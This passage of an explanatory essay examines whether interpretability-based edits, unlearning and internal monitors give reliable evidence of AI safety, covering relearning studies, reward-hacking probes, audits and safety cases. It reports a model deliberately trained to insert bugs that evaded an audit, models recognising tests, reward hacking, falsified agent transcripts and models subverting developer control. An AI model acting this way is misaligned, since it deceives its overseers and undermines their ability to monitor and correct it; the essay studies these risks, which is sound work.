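DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability, then regained nearly all of it within two epochs. After eight epochs, the last layer's share of the neurons that responded most to locations had fallen from 22 to 9 percent, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, had risen from 14 to 20 percent. Neurons that came to respond to locations had often responded to something similar before. One in layer 5 had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" and later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

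The recovery is less surprising than it sounds, because the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names. The experiment shows that a damaged model can quickly relearn a concept from labelled examples, but not that the concept returns without such training. The removal also affected more than locations. DistilBERT's F1 fell by 94.9 percent for locations and by 96 percent for all names, so the model had lost the whole task. The evidence that the concept moved is weaker than the evidence that it recovered, because the ranking is relative and would always put some neurons in the top half.

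In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the location neurons. The paper calls this unsurprising because random neurons probably don't represent concepts that matter for the task, but if so, removing them should do less damage. A simpler reading is that the location neurons were easy to read but not especially important to the model. All three models are small by current standards. The GPT-2 model seems to be the smallest version, with 12 layers, although the paper gives the size of the largest version.

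Later studies use harder tests of whether removed information is gone. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) removed 18 concepts from Gemma 2 2B and then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs about each concept that did not contain the answers to the test questions. If the model can answer again after such training, the information must have survived the removal. Accuracy recovered within two epochs for two existing methods, RMU and CRISP. A training technique meant to make removal more durable changed the result by only about one point. The paper suggests that this technique helps more when the removal can change more parameters, while RMU changes only a few neighbouring layers and CRISP only a small add-on. If that is right, confining an edit to a small region leaves less room to make it last.

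*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three removal methods on Zephyr-7B, including its own, K-FADE. None withstood fine-tuning on related documents, and nearly all of the model's performance on a test of hazardous biology returned within 200 steps. K-FADE held up best when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Reapplying the same weight change after fine-tuning restored part of the removal, which helps a company that keeps control of its model but not one that has published the weights.

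Whether the forgotten content returns depends on the later training data. The BLUR benchmark had suggested that the topic of the data matters most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested topic and sentence form separately. Harmless examples in the same format as the forgotten content brought it back even when they were about other people or things, while examples about the same people or things in a different format did not. A developer who checks later training data only for the forbidden subject could therefore miss the data that undoes the edit.

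Some methods resist relearning better than others. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserved part of a model for biology during training and then removed that part, which made relearning much slower than RMU did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that such comparisons are difficult when methods initially remove different amounts of knowledge. If one method lowers accuracy to 40 percent and relearning raises it to 55, while another lowers it to 28 percent and relearning raises it to 50, the second has the larger rebound but still leaves less knowledge. When the paper compared versions that had forgotten the same amount, its own method, MCU, still reduced relearning.

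*Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the most recent of these studies, had models unlearn 10 percent of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the removed data. It measured how much of the beginning of an answer a model needed to reproduce the rest. With the unlearning method RMU, the forgotten answers became easier to extract again, especially when the method updated each weight separately instead of treating each weight matrix as a whole. Models that used another method, NPO, with the matrix version of the update stayed close to a model that had never seen the removed data, so relearning isn't inevitable, at least with this little retraining.

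These tests mostly concern knowledge, which has right answers, and toxicity may behave differently. But two earlier findings give little reason to be confident that control over toxicity will hold. Thirty examples partly restored harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' study, and preference training left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

### Other wordings, languages and long conversations

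An intervention can fail when the inputs change, even if the model is not retrained. Suppose an engineer subtracts 3 units along a toxicity direction because toxic test prompts never exceeded 3. A prompt that reaches 8 still has 5 units left. Damping reduces the signal by a fixed proportion, so it also leaves more behind when the signal is stronger. Projecting out the whole direction removes the signal at any strength, but it can miss a new wording whose toxicity the model represents along another direction.

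The Jigsaw comments and RealToxicityPrompts are in English, so a study that uses only these gives no evidence about other languages. A neuron that responds to English swear words may be inactive on a Spanish insult, and damping it would then change nothing. Even when a toxicity neuron responds in several languages, the model may produce toxic text in one of them through other neurons. Checking whether control holds in another language requires a translated test, with classifiers and human raters that work in that language.

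The kind of task matters as well. The simulated aphasias described earlier, for example, often failed to carry over from storytelling to giving instructions.

Long conversations add more chances to fail. If every reply has a 0.1 percent chance of being toxic, and the replies are independent, a conversation of 50 replies contains a toxic one with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Replies in the same conversation usually aren't independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input for later ones. A single insult could make further insults more likely.

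Some failures appear only after several conversations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test with a model deliberately trained to insert bugs and flaws into code. The model did this only after several sessions with the same memory file, and Anthropic's audit missed it. The audit had succeeded in all earlier such exercises, and a separate system that monitors the model in use did catch the behaviour. The company concludes that its audits can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. A toxicity benchmark can likewise miss toxic output that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers.

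### Monitors and switches

A region can be useful for detecting a behaviour without being useful for stopping it. Detection only requires a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. That signal can be a side effect, in which case removing it doesn't stop the behaviour.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes such a monitor. Reward hacking means that a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by cheating on a test. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and trained probes to detect it with little compute while a model is working. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether suppressing the signal would stop the reward hacking.

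Wang and Veitch also found that randomly chosen attention heads gave control over truthfulness, even though probes trained on those heads were not particularly accurate. Anyone looking for heads to monitor would have passed them over.

Even a good monitor gives many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 1,000 of a million outputs are toxic, a monitor that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is correct. This may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the output.

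Using the same region to control a concept and to monitor it can hide failures. If an engineer removes a direction from the residual stream, a monitor that reads along that direction afterwards always shows zero, even if the model still writes insults through another mechanism. Retraining can have a similar effect by moving a concept to neurons that the monitor doesn't read.

An inactive region therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is absent, even in an unedited model. The concept may lie elsewhere, or the inputs may not have activated it. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a May 2025 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, raises the same problem for deception. Nanda asks how researchers could know they hadn't missed the relevant part, and whether they would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model. One reader suggested in reply running only the 99.9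 percent that people understand. Another objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of a model that they address.

### Internal evidence in safety assurance

Developers of advanced models increasingly have to explain why they consider a model safe enough to use. One format for this is the safety case, which industries such as car manufacturing and healthcare already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how to adapt the format to AI, quotes a definition under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore covers only a particular use and setting, and the sampling calculation is limited in the same way. There is still dispute over how much a safety case can gain from evidence from inside a model.

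Nanda's post argues against relying heavily on interpretability to detect deception, because interpretability has serious sources of error, including superposition and imperfect tools. Nanda once accepted the argument for relying on it, which is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can give any answer its developers hope for, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. The post mentions Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* as a recent version of the case for interpretability as a route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda now recommends a portfolio of methods, in which interpretability is valuable mainly because its mistakes may differ from those of other checks. If one check misses 20 percent of problems, another misses 30 percent, and their misses are independent, both miss only 6 percent. If the weaker check also misses every problem the stronger one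 misses, adding it gains nothing.

According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complex environments. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises an interview with Nanda as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

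The most detailed public accounts of how a company uses this evidence come from Anthropic. In its February report, Anthropic said it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment by studying the model alone. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but not misalignment that stayed inactive in the contexts they studied. In its April update, Anthropic described the internal work on recent models as limited but drew some further reassurance from it.

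The April update also reports an intervention on activations as evidence of safety. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested and repeated many of the tests. Misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions increased modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are reassuring only if the suppression worked, and Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misbehaviour of this kind.

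By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument behind the new rating. Anthropic's report defines misalignment as a property of the model's computation that "need not be observable", but much of its case depends on the claim that current models are poor at hiding what they do. The report concedes that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so, and he is somewhat reassured by evidence from a newer tool that puts activations into words.

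Natural language autoencoders provide the strongest case so far for using internal evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. A test based only on the model's output could not have found these cases directly. In a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

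The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) similarly argues that readable internal evidence still needs checking, and tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on evidence that belongs to a different case.

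There is also a practical reason to look inside models: their written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models fully to work that can help safety within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written records can also be falsified. Henry notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts. The evaluator METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed.

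Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make about models that might subvert the developers' control: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that the developers would detect subversive reasoning. Internal monitors could support the last claim most directly, but they can't replace records of training or use. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that methods for measuring whether models might undermine human control are not settled, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to game them.

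On present evidence, an internal signal that independent methods confirm is a good reason to investigate or delay a model, while the absence of a signal can only slightly strengthen a case that rests mainly on other evidence. The same holds for more modest promises about toxicity, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

| Promise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The edit reduces toxicity on prompts like these | A lower rate on held-out prompts, with coherent output |
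| At most 0.1 percent of outputs are toxic in a particular use | About 3,000 independent samples from that use with no toxic output, and a classifier that misses very little |
| The effect carries over to other wordings, languages and long conversations | Separate tests of each, with a separate limit on the failure rate |
| The concept is gone from the model | Relearning no faster than in a model that never learned it, across several kinds of training data |
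| A monitor will detect the behaviour | Known rates of missed cases and false alarms in actual use, measured again after every edit or retraining |
| The edit withstands deliberate attack | Repeated attempts by skilled outsiders, which can reveal failures but can't rule them out |
| The model will never show the behaviour | No available test is enough |
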